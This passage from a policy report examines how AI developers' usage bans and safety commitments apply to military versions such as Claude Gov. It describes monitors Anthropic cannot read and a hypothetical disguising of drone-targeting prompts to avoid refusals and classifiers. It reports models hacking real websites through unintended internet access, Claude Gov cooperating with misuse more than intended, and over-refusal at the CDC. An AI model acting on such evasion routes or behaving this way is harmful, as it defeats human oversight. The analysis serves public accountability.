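2. Palantir signs a contract with the agency. The standard agreement that Palantir offers federal buyers contains a list of restrictions, but they concern matters such as hacking, copying the software and building competing products. Surveillance is not among them. The agreement does require the customer to comply with "open source or similar licenses" that third parties attach to parts of the product. Palantir could argue that this covers Anthropic's usage policy, but a government lawyer could reply that a policy on surveillance has little in common with an open-source license. Unless the agency's order mentions the ban, it could easily disappear at this step.

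3. The agency tells its staff. Palantir's agreement makes the agency responsible for informing its users of their obligations and for any breach they commit. If the agency's training never mentions Anthropic's policy, the analyst may break it without knowing that it exists.

4. Someone reports the violation. The agency has to notify Palantir if it becomes aware of one, but that duty does not extend to Anthropic, which cannot see the analyst's request. Nor could Anthropic count on finding a record later. According to Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*, Palantir obtains guarantees that the outside companies hosting its models keep no customer data from prompts or answers. This is a sensible protection for secret data, but it also leaves less evidence of misuse outside the agency.

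The second contract could be written better. Palantir's federal agreement licenses the software only for the purposes named in the order, so an order limited to foreign intelligence analysis would rule out the protest search without mentioning Anthropic. Palantir could then object to the search as a breach of its own license.

Under Palantir's (2026) terms for public buyers in the United Kingdom, a restriction could reach the customer in two other ways. The terms require the customer to follow a separate list of "Use Case Restrictions", and Palantir could add a developer's ban to that list. They also provide for outside services that the customer uses under its own agreement with the supplier. An agency that got Claude that way would accept Anthropic's terms directly, as it does when it orders through Carahsoft.

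None of this would help Anthropic discover the search, but it would at least make clear that the agency had agreed not to conduct it. That is useful because lawyers and inspectors inside the agency can read the contract even if the developer can't see the system.

### The Pentagon and OpenAI's models on Azure

In March 2026, WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service in 2023, when OpenAI's usage policy still banned military use. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the service became available to the US government in 2023, under Microsoft's terms of service. The spokesperson did not specify when the Pentagon gained access, but said the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025. This is consistent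 with Microsoft's April 2025 announcement, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*.

OpenAI had already answered a similar question two years earlier. In October 2023, a Microsoft employee gave a presentation on uses of OpenAI's tools at a Pentagon training seminar. The employee suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, the software that helps commanders direct troops and airstrikes. When The Intercept asked about it in April 2024, Microsoft said that it had pitched the idea but that the work had not begun. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeous said the company had not been involved in the presentation, had not sold any tools to the Department of Defense, and had "no evidence" that anyone had used its models in this way.

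These answers are compatible with WIRED's report, since OpenAI had sold nothing to the Pentagon and Microsoft was the seller. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) reports that Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defense customers in June 2023, seven months before OpenAI lifted its ban. This is good evidence that defense customers could buy OpenAI's technology during the ban. The evidence that the Pentagon experimented with it is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources, and it does not show what the experiments were for.

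OpenAI's ban on military use probably never applied to the Pentagon, because it was addressed to OpenAI's users and the Pentagon was Microsoft's customer. Gizmodo's headline used the word "workaround", which implies that someone evaded a rule. But unless Microsoft had promised OpenAI to pass the ban on, nobody broke a contract. Microsoft insisted that its own policies governed, which suggests that it had made no such promise. The agreement between the two companies would settle this, but it is not public. Anyone who read OpenAI's policy in 2023 would have concluded, probably wrongly, that the military could not use its models.

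The same thing happened after OpenAI dropped the ban. In a document dated September 30, 2024, US Africa Command, which runs American military operations in most of Africa, justified buying less than $15 million of cloud services directly from Microsoft. The command described access to OpenAI's tools as "essential" to its mission. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company "does not have a partnership with US Africa Command" and referred questions to Microsoft, which did not immediately respond. The spokesperson did not mention any review of this use by OpenAI.

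Israel's military also bought OpenAI's models through Azure, according to documents and data that Fortune (2025) described. OpenAI again said that it had no partnership with the customer and pointed to its usage policies.

OpenAI's replies may all have been accurate, but a military can use OpenAI's models without having a partnership with the company. To get its restrictions into Azure customers' contracts, OpenAI would have had to press Microsoft, its largest investor, which can't have been easy.

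### The Maduro operation and the question to Palantir

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports said that the military had used Claude in the operation and that an Anthropic executive afterwards asked Palantir about the model's role. The Pentagon made that question part of its case against Anthropic.

Michael gave the Pentagon's interpretation in his March memo, writing that "during a time of active military operations" Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of its technology that its contract with the main contractor clearly permitted. He later explained in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned whether the use was proper in a comment to a company that supplied the department with operational support software. To the Pentagon, this looked like a supplier second-guessing a military operation,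 and Michael listed it among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

Anthropic denied that it was trying to influence operations. Before the government acted against the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that situation. In a public statement on February 26, Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

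The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found very little in the record to support the Pentagon's interpretation. The record did not establish whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic had taken to stop the use, and the government did not dispute that Amodei had given the assurance. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had done more than ask a question, though it did not find that the question was innocent.

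Both sides thus agreed that the military had not broken the usage policy. A raid to capture one man is not mass surveillance of Americans, and it is not autonomous warfare as long as people direct it. They disagreed about whether a developer may ask what its model did.

Anthropic's federal terms include a duty to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, which suggests that a developer may ask an integrator how its model is being used. If Palantir's contract contained a similar clause, the Anthropic executive was entitled to ask Palantir about compliance, though perhaps not to get an answer about a classified raid. The Pentagon's discomfort is understandable, because a commander would not want a software company discussing a secret operation with another contractor. But a developer that can't see how an agency uses its model can do little to find out except ask the integrator. After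 what happened to Anthropic, other developers will probably be slower to ask.

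## What the developer can see and change on a classified network

When a business sends Claude a request over the internet, Anthropic can score the request, block the answer, suspend the account or take the model offline. It can do none of these things on a classified network, which is probably why one of its executives had to ask Palantir about the Maduro operation.

Most of the reliable information about this comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits. The company filed sworn declarations from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on both in its August order. Anthropic had a motive to present itself as powerless, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage operations. But the Pentagon, which controls the networks and had reason to contradict the declarations,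 offered no evidence against them. The declarations therefore seem reliable for Claude as the Pentagon was using it in early 2026, though they may not apply to other developers' models.

| | Claude on Anthropic's own service | Claude Gov on a Pentagon network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behavior | Present | Present, but adapted to government work |
| Scoring of requests | Anthropic can act on the results | A monitor records scores that Anthropic cannot read |
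| Blocking of requests | Possible in some cases | The monitor cannot intervene |
| Shutting down the model | Anthropic can do it | Anthropic cannot do it |
| Changing the model | Anthropic decides when | The Pentagon decides when, after tests of a complete new model |
| Usage policy | A contract with software behind it | A contract alone |

### What training leaves in the model

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. That file contains whatever the model has learned to do or avoid, so trained behavior survives the move to a classified network.

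Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The company also trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of written principles. Kaplan's examples of these principles were balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

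The weapons rule is relatively easy to apply, because a request for a nerve agent recipe looks much the same whoever sends it. The principles depend more on context, and the model has only the context that the application supplies. An integrator might state in its instructions that the user is a foreign intelligence analyst with a lawful order, but Claude Gov has no way to check this.

On a closed network, a model trained to do so can still refuse a request, answer only part of it, or point out that it may be illegal. This slows the user down and may give a reluctant analyst an argument for not going ahead. But a refusal doesn't alert anyone, and the user can rephrase the request or split it into pieces that look harmless.

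The user can also try another model, and software could make the switch automatically. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the state own the software that assigns tasks to models and chooses a fallback when one is unavailable or restricted. The aim is to stop a supplier's rules from limiting military decisions. In such a system, a refusal from Claude might send the request to a competitor's model.

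### Fewer refusals in Claude Gov

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better than the standard version of Claude, which may refuse to work with it. Such caution is reasonable on the public internet, where a user who uploads a document marked Secret may have stolen it, but it makes little sense inside an intelligence agency, where analysts read these documents as part of their work.

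This was a change to the model itself, in addition to the more permissive usage policy. Without it, an agency with a permissive contract would still get the commercial model's refusals.

The commercial model's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 were a similar problem. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a model trained to avoid biological weapons may well misclassify such questions as harmful. The Northern District court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was dissatisfied with how Anthropic resolved the issue.

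Government lawyers nevertheless repeatedly cited the incident as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority was more receptive to this kind of evidence, and wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The CDC's trouble was probably one of those occasions, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which the CDC was not using.

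"More than one occasion" isn't a refusal rate either. It could describe a model that refused one legitimate request in ten or one in a million. The Pentagon could measure the rate by counting refusals in its tests before deployment. Indirect evidence suggests that refusals were not a big problem for the military. Anthropic said its government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over usage restrictions. That is the company's own account, but Hegseth also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in February 2026, at the meeting where he threatened to exclude the company.

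Claude Gov's trained behavior is the only one of Anthropic's protections that can stop a request on a classified network. Training the model to be more willing may remove useful refusals along with unwanted ones, especially when a legitimate request and a prohibited one look alike.

### A monitor that Anthropic cannot read

Runtime safeguards often rely on a classifier, a second, smaller model that reads each request, and sometimes the answer, and scores how likely they are to involve a forbidden use. The operator sets the thresholds. A moderately high score might flag a conversation for review, and a very high one might stop the answer. The commercial version of Claude has software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene.

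Claude Gov has a much weaker version. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything or affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that after deployment it could not operate or access any "classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". (A probe examines a model's internal activity instead of its text.)

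A score is useful only if somebody reads it. The agency or its contractors might do so, and a high score could lead an inspector to a suspicious conversation. But the scores would be hard to interpret, because military intelligence is full of text about explosives, assassinations and troop movements, and a classifier designed for the public would probably give high scores to a lot of legitimate work. Somebody who knew the mission could tell that work from misuse, but Anthropic's safety staff would need to read the prompts as well as the scores.

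Full logs would be much more informative. Wei and Shu recommend that the military record the model and version behind each answer, the prompts, any rules that the request triggered, and what the human operators did. Their worry, the opposite of Anthropic's, is that a supplier's software might suppress an answer in an emergency and leave the military unable to find out why. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not test the design. The logs would give an inspector general plenty of evidence, but the institution whose conduct is in question would hold the whole record.

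### Why a deployed copy does not change

The Pentagon initially claimed that Anthropic had far more control than this. In his March 2 memo, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. On March 17 he swore in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do so. In his next declaration, a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risks of updates. At summary judgment, the government told the Northern District court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

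Anthropic's evidence makes the retreat easy to understand. A deployed copy of Claude is static, meaning its weights do not change with use. Anthropic's staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify the model or turn it off, and Anthropic said there was "no back door or remote kill switch". Michael had also warned of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, but that cannot happen to a copy Anthropic cannot reach. A static model does go out of date, but the Pentagon would have that problem with any supplier.

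Updates don't give Anthropic access either. A software company can often patch a small part of a program, but to change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The new model then has to pass the cloud host's and the Pentagon's usual tests, and the Pentagon decides when to deploy it.

These tests can't rule out every hidden flaw, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Michael's memo reasonably described AI models as opaque. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. It also offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate, and did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in its systems had found anything malicious.

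The approval process protects the Pentagon from sudden changes, but it also delays fixes. If Anthropic discovered that a certain phrase reliably got Claude to ignore its training, it could set a classifier to block the phrase on its own service, perhaps on the same day. The copies on classified networks would remain vulnerable until the Pentagon approved a new version.

If a newspaper revealed that an agency was using Claude to watch protesters, Anthropic could train the next version to refuse, but it could not change the version the agency already had. Releasing new versions is Anthropic's only technical way to influence how the Pentagon uses Claude, and the courts disagreed about the risk this creates. In response to the kill-switch argument, the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses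 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic's engineers are a partial exception to its lack of access. In a later declaration, Michael argued that the company could still affect its models after delivery, and he mentioned engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the department can give them access, and that they work on the department's behalf and under its oversight. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (March 2026), Amodei offered the engineers' continued support while the Pentagon moved to other suppliers. An engineer fixing a slow system may well see what an agency uses Claude for. But the engineer can't lawfully describe classified work to colleagues without clearance, so Anthropic as a company may learn nothing from it.

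### "A purely contractual limit"

No software on the network checks an analyst's request against Anthropic's usage policy and blocks it if it violates the ban on mass surveillance. This is why the Northern District court called the policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit". By contrast, a company that licenses a fixed number of software copies can usually prevent additional copies from starting.

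Anthropic's usage policy is separate from Claude's training. Anthropic can negotiate the policy with each customer and change it by editing a document. Training gives the model general tendencies, such as respect for privacy, which overlap with the policy but don't match it exactly. Claude can therefore refuse something that its user's contract allows, or carry out a prohibited request that looks innocent. The D.C. Circuit majority stressed that Anthropic encodes its restrictions into Claude. That description of the technology is compatible with the other court's, although the two courts reached opposite results.

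According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role in operations, and it proposed contract language that would have disavowed one. A commander would understandably dislike having to make that call. But even on Michael's account, the call could have changed only what the contract allowed, because nobody at Anthropic could have unlocked the model during the call or locked it again afterward.

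### OpenAI's safety software and cleared staff

OpenAI describes a more active role for itself in its published account of its Pentagon agreement. The company says its models run only in the cloud, where it operates and updates its own safety software, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances remain involved. According to the company, these arrangements let it independently verify that the Pentagon is respecting OpenAI's limits.

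"Cloud-only" means that the model runs in a data center, not on a drone or a soldier's laptop. The main advantage is that every request passes through a place where safety software can examine it. OpenAI presents cloud-only deployment as a protection against autonomous weapons, which may have to operate without a connection. However, a model in a data center can still send commands to a weapon while the weapon is connected, and a data center is the natural place to run mass surveillance.

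If OpenAI's software can block requests, it is much stronger than Claude Gov's monitor, because a blocking classifier works even when nobody is watching, including in an air-gapped data center. Updating it is harder there, because somebody has to carry each new version into the network, presumably with its operators' approval. A classifier can also assess only the content it receives. It might catch an openly worded order to track protesters, but it would struggle with ten thousand separate requests to summarize one person's movements, unless OpenAI had designed it to look for such patterns. It also could not tell whether a judge had approved a search.

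The cleared staff may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because a person can read a flagged conversation and ask what a project is for. But they would depend on the agency's cooperation, because a clearance makes someone eligible to see secret information, while the agency still decides whether they need to see it. If the staff discovered a violation, they could object inside the program or go to an inspector general, but they could not simply report the details to OpenAI's headquarters.

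Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo of February 27, which The Information published. The memo was highly critical of both OpenAI and the Pentagon, and Amodei wrote it within hours of the Pentagon saying it would cut ties with Anthropic, so it is not a neutral assessment. If the software can stop a request, "theater" is also too strong a word. But the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own description, which is weaker evidence than sworn declarations that the Pentagon had a chance to dispute. It would help to know who reads the flags and whether the Pentagon can switch the software off.

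The Pentagon's positions on Anthropic and OpenAI are hard to reconcile on technical grounds. It objected to Anthropic partly because it feared the company could interfere with a running model, which Anthropic could not do. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon then accepted safety software that OpenAI runs and updates on the Pentagon's networks.

### A drone that fires without approval

Suppose a Pentagon program office had wanted Claude to control an armed drone while Claude was still in use. The office could have written software that sent Claude Gov the drone's camera images and the rules for attacking, then asked it to answer "fire" or "hold". If the answer was "fire", the drone would have launched a missile without anyone's approval. The D.C. Circuit majority described something very similar as a possible use of Claude in war. The usage policy plainly prohibited such a use.

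The office would first have to connect Claude to the drone. According to an interview in Scientific American, Claude sat on top of existing software, in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment, and had no connection to "effectors", the systems that carry out actions such as firing a weapon. Engineers, perhaps from the integrator, would have to build that connection, and the officials responsible for the network's security would have to approve it. They would all notice what the project was for. The integrator's staff would also have a reason to object, because their employer had agreed to Anthropic's ban.

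Testers might notice too. If the office needed a new version of Claude, they would try prompts like those the drone would send. But they work for the cloud host or the Pentagon, and their job is to check whether the model is secure and performs well, not whether its use complies with Anthropic's policy. If the office used a copy that the Pentagon had already approved, there might be no new test of the model.

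Claude Gov might refuse if the office told it that its answer would be used to kill people without human review. The office could avoid a refusal by leaving out the missile and asking only whether the vehicle in the picture meets a list of criteria. Claude would probably answer, because the prompt would look like an ordinary request to label an image.

The monitor would record a score for every prompt, and the open version would probably score higher than the disguised one, but the monitor could not stop the missile in either case. If the agency had turned on activity logging and kept the prompts, an inspector could later reconstruct what had happened, but would first need a reason to look.

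OpenAI's arrangement would make the project somewhat harder to hide. The classifier might block the open version of the prompt but would probably let the disguised one through. A cleared employee with access to the traffic might still become suspicious if they saw someone asking ChatGPT about a new picture every two seconds. The cloud-only rule would make no difference as long as the drone stayed connected to the data center.

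Anthropic would find out only if somebody at the agency or one of its contractors told the company, or if the story reached the press.

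## Whether published safety commitments cover national-security versions

AI developers also make public safety commitments about their own conduct, such as promising to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, maintain certain safeguards, or publish test results. These commitments bind the developer, unlike usage restrictions, which bind the customer. An agency that used Claude to design a weapon would violate a usage restriction, whereas Anthropic would violate a safety commitment if it released a model without the tests it promised. A government exception relaxes the usage restrictions for the agency but does not release the developer from its commitments.

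Developers wrote most of these commitments with commercial products in mind, and the texts rarely mention military or intelligence versions. A single word, such as "publicly", can determine whether a commitment covers Claude Gov.

### Testing before release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must present evidence about what the models can do and how Anthropic limits the dangers. It must cover "all publicly deployed" models, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Claude Gov fits neither description because the public can't use it and it runs on customers' networks. Anthropic may voluntarily include other models, but doing so does not add to its commitments.

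If Anthropic built a much stronger Claude Gov and supplied it only to classified networks, the main text of the policy would not clearly require a public analysis. The gap may be smaller in practice, because Anthropic's staff would probably use such a model internally first, which could bring it under the rule on internal models. Anthropic also seems to have made Claude Gov so far by adapting commercial models rather than building new ones.

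Some of the policy's other promises have no such limit. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, presumably including those with the Pentagon. Anthropic also promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything, but this may not be a breach, because the policy allows exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users. In plans from October 2024 that are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company said it would vet a partner's trustworthiness and intended use to compensate for adjusted safeguards. Everyone who uses Claude Gov has a security clearance, so Anthropic could reasonably treat them as trusted, but the policy does not specify whether a clearance is enough.

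The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers frontier models that the company plans to deploy externally, which, as written, includes a model for the Pentagon. It also calls for a new assessment if a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model means the earlier assessment no longer applies. A defense version with fewer safeguards might well be such a change, but OpenAI decides whether it is. Like Anthropic, OpenAI can count limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard in itself.

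The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety review before external release once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Neither company's framework has a separate rule for defense and intelligence customers, exempts their versions from testing, or promises separate tests for them.

### What Anthropic has published about Claude Gov

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. No system card for Claude Gov appears to be public. In its June 2025 announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic said that the models had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models" but gave no results.

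Anthropic published the first results in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). The main Claude Gov model at the time was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had lightly fine-tuned (trained a little further) to refuse less in classified settings. Anthropic ran an automated behavioral audit on it, in which one AI model acts out many situations with the model being tested and software scores the responses.

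Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often than usual with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse. Anthropic had intended some of this, but in some cases the model's willingness increased beyond what the company intended. Anthropic suggested that the training to refuse less had generalized. It found little or no change in deception or sabotage, and concluded there was no specific reason to worry that Claude Gov would work against its users.

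The most important published finding about Claude Gov is probably that Anthropic made the model less likely to refuse requests than it intended. This matters because on a classified network only the model's training can stop a request. Readers can't tell how large the change was, because Anthropic gave no rates or examples and redacted part of the discussion to protect its intellectual property. The extra cooperation could be as minor as answering more questions about explosives. Anthropic acknowledged that the finding might matter for misuse but set the issue aside because that part of the report was about sabotage.

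The audit was also light. Anthropic argued that most of the evidence in the ordinary Sonnet 4.5's system card still applied to Claude Gov because the two models were so similar. This is convincing for capabilities, since a little extra training is unlikely to make a model much better at biology, but less so for behavior. In the same report, Anthropic described alignment (roughly, whether a model has the goals and values its developer intended) as "very sensitive to the details of finetuning". It published only an automated audit for Claude Gov, whereas its example of a lightweight check on a future variant of its best model also included a review of the training data and a test of the model's ability to carry out a harmful task in secret.

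Anthropic listed the alignment of its other Claude Gov models as "unknown", which is hard to reconcile with its 2025 claim that all of them had undergone the same safety testing as other Claude models. The claim may have referred to tests for something other than alignment, such as dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic did not say which tests it meant.

Anthropic also considered whether Claude might secretly manipulate decisions inside a major government. It thought this unlikely, partly because governments are usually slow to adopt new technology. It assumed that no major government relied on Claude in a way that would let the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) cites press reports that, soon afterwards, US Central Command was using Claude in Maven to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles in the war with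 Iran. This weakens the argument about slow adoption. Whether it also disproves the assumption depends on how closely officers checked Claude's work.

Outside reviewers have not filled the gap. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which does not include the results for Claude Gov. Anthropic's current policy requires a full external review when a report both covers highly capable models, as the company defines them, and has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review of all or part of a report, though that review may be private. In either case, reviewers would see almost everything, except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, which presumably includes classified information about a customer.

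Secrecy does not fully explain why Claude Gov lacks a system card. In June 2026, Anthropic published a single card for Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for a few trusted partners (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could similarly add a few pages to the commercial model's card on how Claude Gov differs, without naming an agency or describing an operation.

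ChatGPT Mil, Gemini for Government and Grok for Government also appear to have no separate system cards. This matters less if they use the same models as the public versions, because the ordinary cards would then describe them fairly well. OpenAI has offered a useful assurance, though not a test result, that it does not provide the Pentagon with models that lack safety training or have their "guardrails off".

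### Monitoring and outside testing

Anthropic regularly publishes accounts of people misusing Claude. The case studies in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026 and involve its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Such reports depend on Anthropic being able to see what users do. The February Risk Report's inventory of models says of Claude Gov that "we do not currently monitor usage", which is consistent with Anthropic's testimony that it cannot read the monitor's scores. The absence of agencies from threat reports would therefore not show whether they misuse Claude.

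Anthropic wrote that it knows too little about government use to test its models under realistic conditions. It might therefore miss a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that an adversary has planted in the model and that only certain inputs trigger. It expected government users to have a fairly good chance of noticing a model moving toward catastrophic harm, for example because of strange recommendations, but rated monitoring as only a weak protection.

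That expectation may be optimistic. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic failed to notice a serious problem in its own tests until a large retrospective review. Its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. A military analyst who sees only a few of a model's answers is not obviously better placed to spot a problem than the company that built the model.

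The government could, in principle, do its own safety testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for risks such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, the government gets access to major new models before and after their "public release". This wording does not clearly cover a version that is never released to the public. CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of Claude Gov.

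In CAISI's work, "national security testing" usually means testing a commercial model for dangers to national security, not testing the version that military and intelligence personnel use. The Pentagon's tests cover that version, but a model that helps with every request could do very well on them.

### The constitution and the charge of "different rules"

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior the company wants Claude to have. For example, it says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. However, Anthropic wrote the document for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and states that some models for specialized uses, which it does not name, "don't fully fit this constitution". When the constitution came out in January 2026, an Anthropic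 spokesperson said that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same document.

Abiri calls this "an extraordinary admission". In his view, the ethical rules apply to consumers but not to the customers for whom they matter most. Once power and contracts are involved, he writes, "different rules apply", and possibly none that Anthropic has published. He adds that the constitution played no part in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because the limits the company was defending were in its contracts.

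Abiri is right about the dispute, but his claim that the constitution does not govern the military's models goes further than the evidence. The spokesperson said only that those models wouldn't "necessarily" be trained on it. A model that doesn't fully fit the constitution may still follow most of it, and Claude Gov inherits most of its behavior from a commercial model. In early 2026 that model was Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released it four months before publishing the constitution, so even the commercial version cannot have been trained on the final text. Anthropic had trained its models on earlier sets of principles, but it has not explained which of those sets Claude Gov is supposed to follow.

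Other critics have asked for better rules in the constitution. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) treated the Pentagon dispute and the use of Claude for targeting in Iran as tests of the constitution's limits. Tech Policy Press' *In Claude We Trust* suggested an explicit requirement that any use in armed conflict comply with the laws of war, with Claude flagging duties such as verifying a target in real time before it recommends an attack. The proposal is sensible, but adding it to the constitution would do little good unless Anthropic also trained Claude Gov on it.

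Anthropic's spokesperson had already addressed such concerns, saying that the company did not offer alternative constitutions to specialized customers "at this time" and that government users still had to follow the usage policy, which prohibits undermining democratic processes. The second point is weaker than it sounds because it relies on the agency's promise to follow a usage restriction, rather than on a safety commitment from Anthropic about how the model will behave.

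There are good reasons for the rules to differ, since much of what Anthropic calls misuse by the public is ordinary military work. The complaint that the rules are unpublished is harder to answer, since Anthropic could list the changes in Claude Gov's training in general terms without revealing secrets. In fairness to Anthropic, the critics' best evidence comes from its own Risk Report, and its competitors do not appear to have published anything comparable about their defense versions.

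### What the law requires

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they have since become a foundation for laws in the European Union, California and New York. These laws leave considerable room for national-security versions of models.

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. A developer that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must therefore still comply with the Act, even though an army's purely military use of it is exempt. The exclusion refers to AI "systems", while the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so it is less clear whether the exclusion applies if a developer sells a model on its own to a European defense ministry. This question hardly affects Claude Gov, because Anthropic makes it for US agencies.

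California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has no general military exclusion. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. This can make a voluntary promise legally binding, but does not broaden it. Anthropic addresses its duties under the law in a separate compliance document, so promises that appear only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may still be voluntary.

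The law also requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, whether or not the public can use it. Suppose Anthropic trained a new version of Claude Gov to plan cyberattacks and delivered it only to the Pentagon. That would seem to be a deployment, but several provisions could keep the public from learning much about it:

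- Anthropic could argue that light fine-tuning is not a substantial modification, in which case it would not have to publish a new report.
- The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Anthropic would not have to assess the damage from a lawful American cyberattack, though it might still have to assess the risk of the model escaping its users' control.
- Anthropic could redact information to protect national security, as long as it described and justified the redactions as far as the reason for them allowed, and kept the original for five years.
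- The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract might therefore override the duty to publish.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer falsely claimed that its defense version had undergone the same catastrophic-risk tests as its public one, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but would first have to find out which tests the developer had run.

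New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it probably treats federal deployments similarly. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The shorter deadline will make little difference on a classified network, where the developer may never learn of an incident.

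## The all lawful uses standard and the agreements written around it

Since January 2026, the Pentagon's policy has been to buy AI models on terms that let it use them for anything the law allows, with the law rather than the developer setting the limits. Officials have called this standard "all lawful uses", "any lawful use" and "lawful operational use". OpenAI and Google accepted it but negotiated language on surveillance and autonomous weapons. How much that language adds to the limits already in law depends on its exact wording.

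### What different clauses would allow

Suppose again that an analyst wants to search purchased phone-location records for everyone who attended political protests in three cities, and that the agency's lawyers have decided the search is legal. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would still rule it out, because the ban covers legal surveillance too. Under the all lawful uses standard, the analyst can go ahead even if the developer thinks the law is outdated or the lawyers have misread it, because the agency's lawyers are the first to decide whether a use is lawful.

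Some contracts contain a clause that restates existing law, such as a promise that the agency will respect the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. This clause wouldn't stop the search either, but an illegal search would also be a breach of contract, so the developer could try to end the agreement without waiting for a victim to sue.

A statement that a system is "not intended" for surveillance is weaker still. Like a heater label that reads "not intended for outdoor use", it gives a warning without the buyer promising anything. If the agency ran the search anyway, the developer could say it had disapproved but might have no breach to complain about.

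A clause that refers to the law can also be frozen, meaning it points to the law as it stood on a given date. Freezing matters most for the Pentagon's internal directives, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress.

### The January 2026 memorandum

In a January 9 strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, or until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explained that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that governs the department's use of force in general, instead of a special, higher one.

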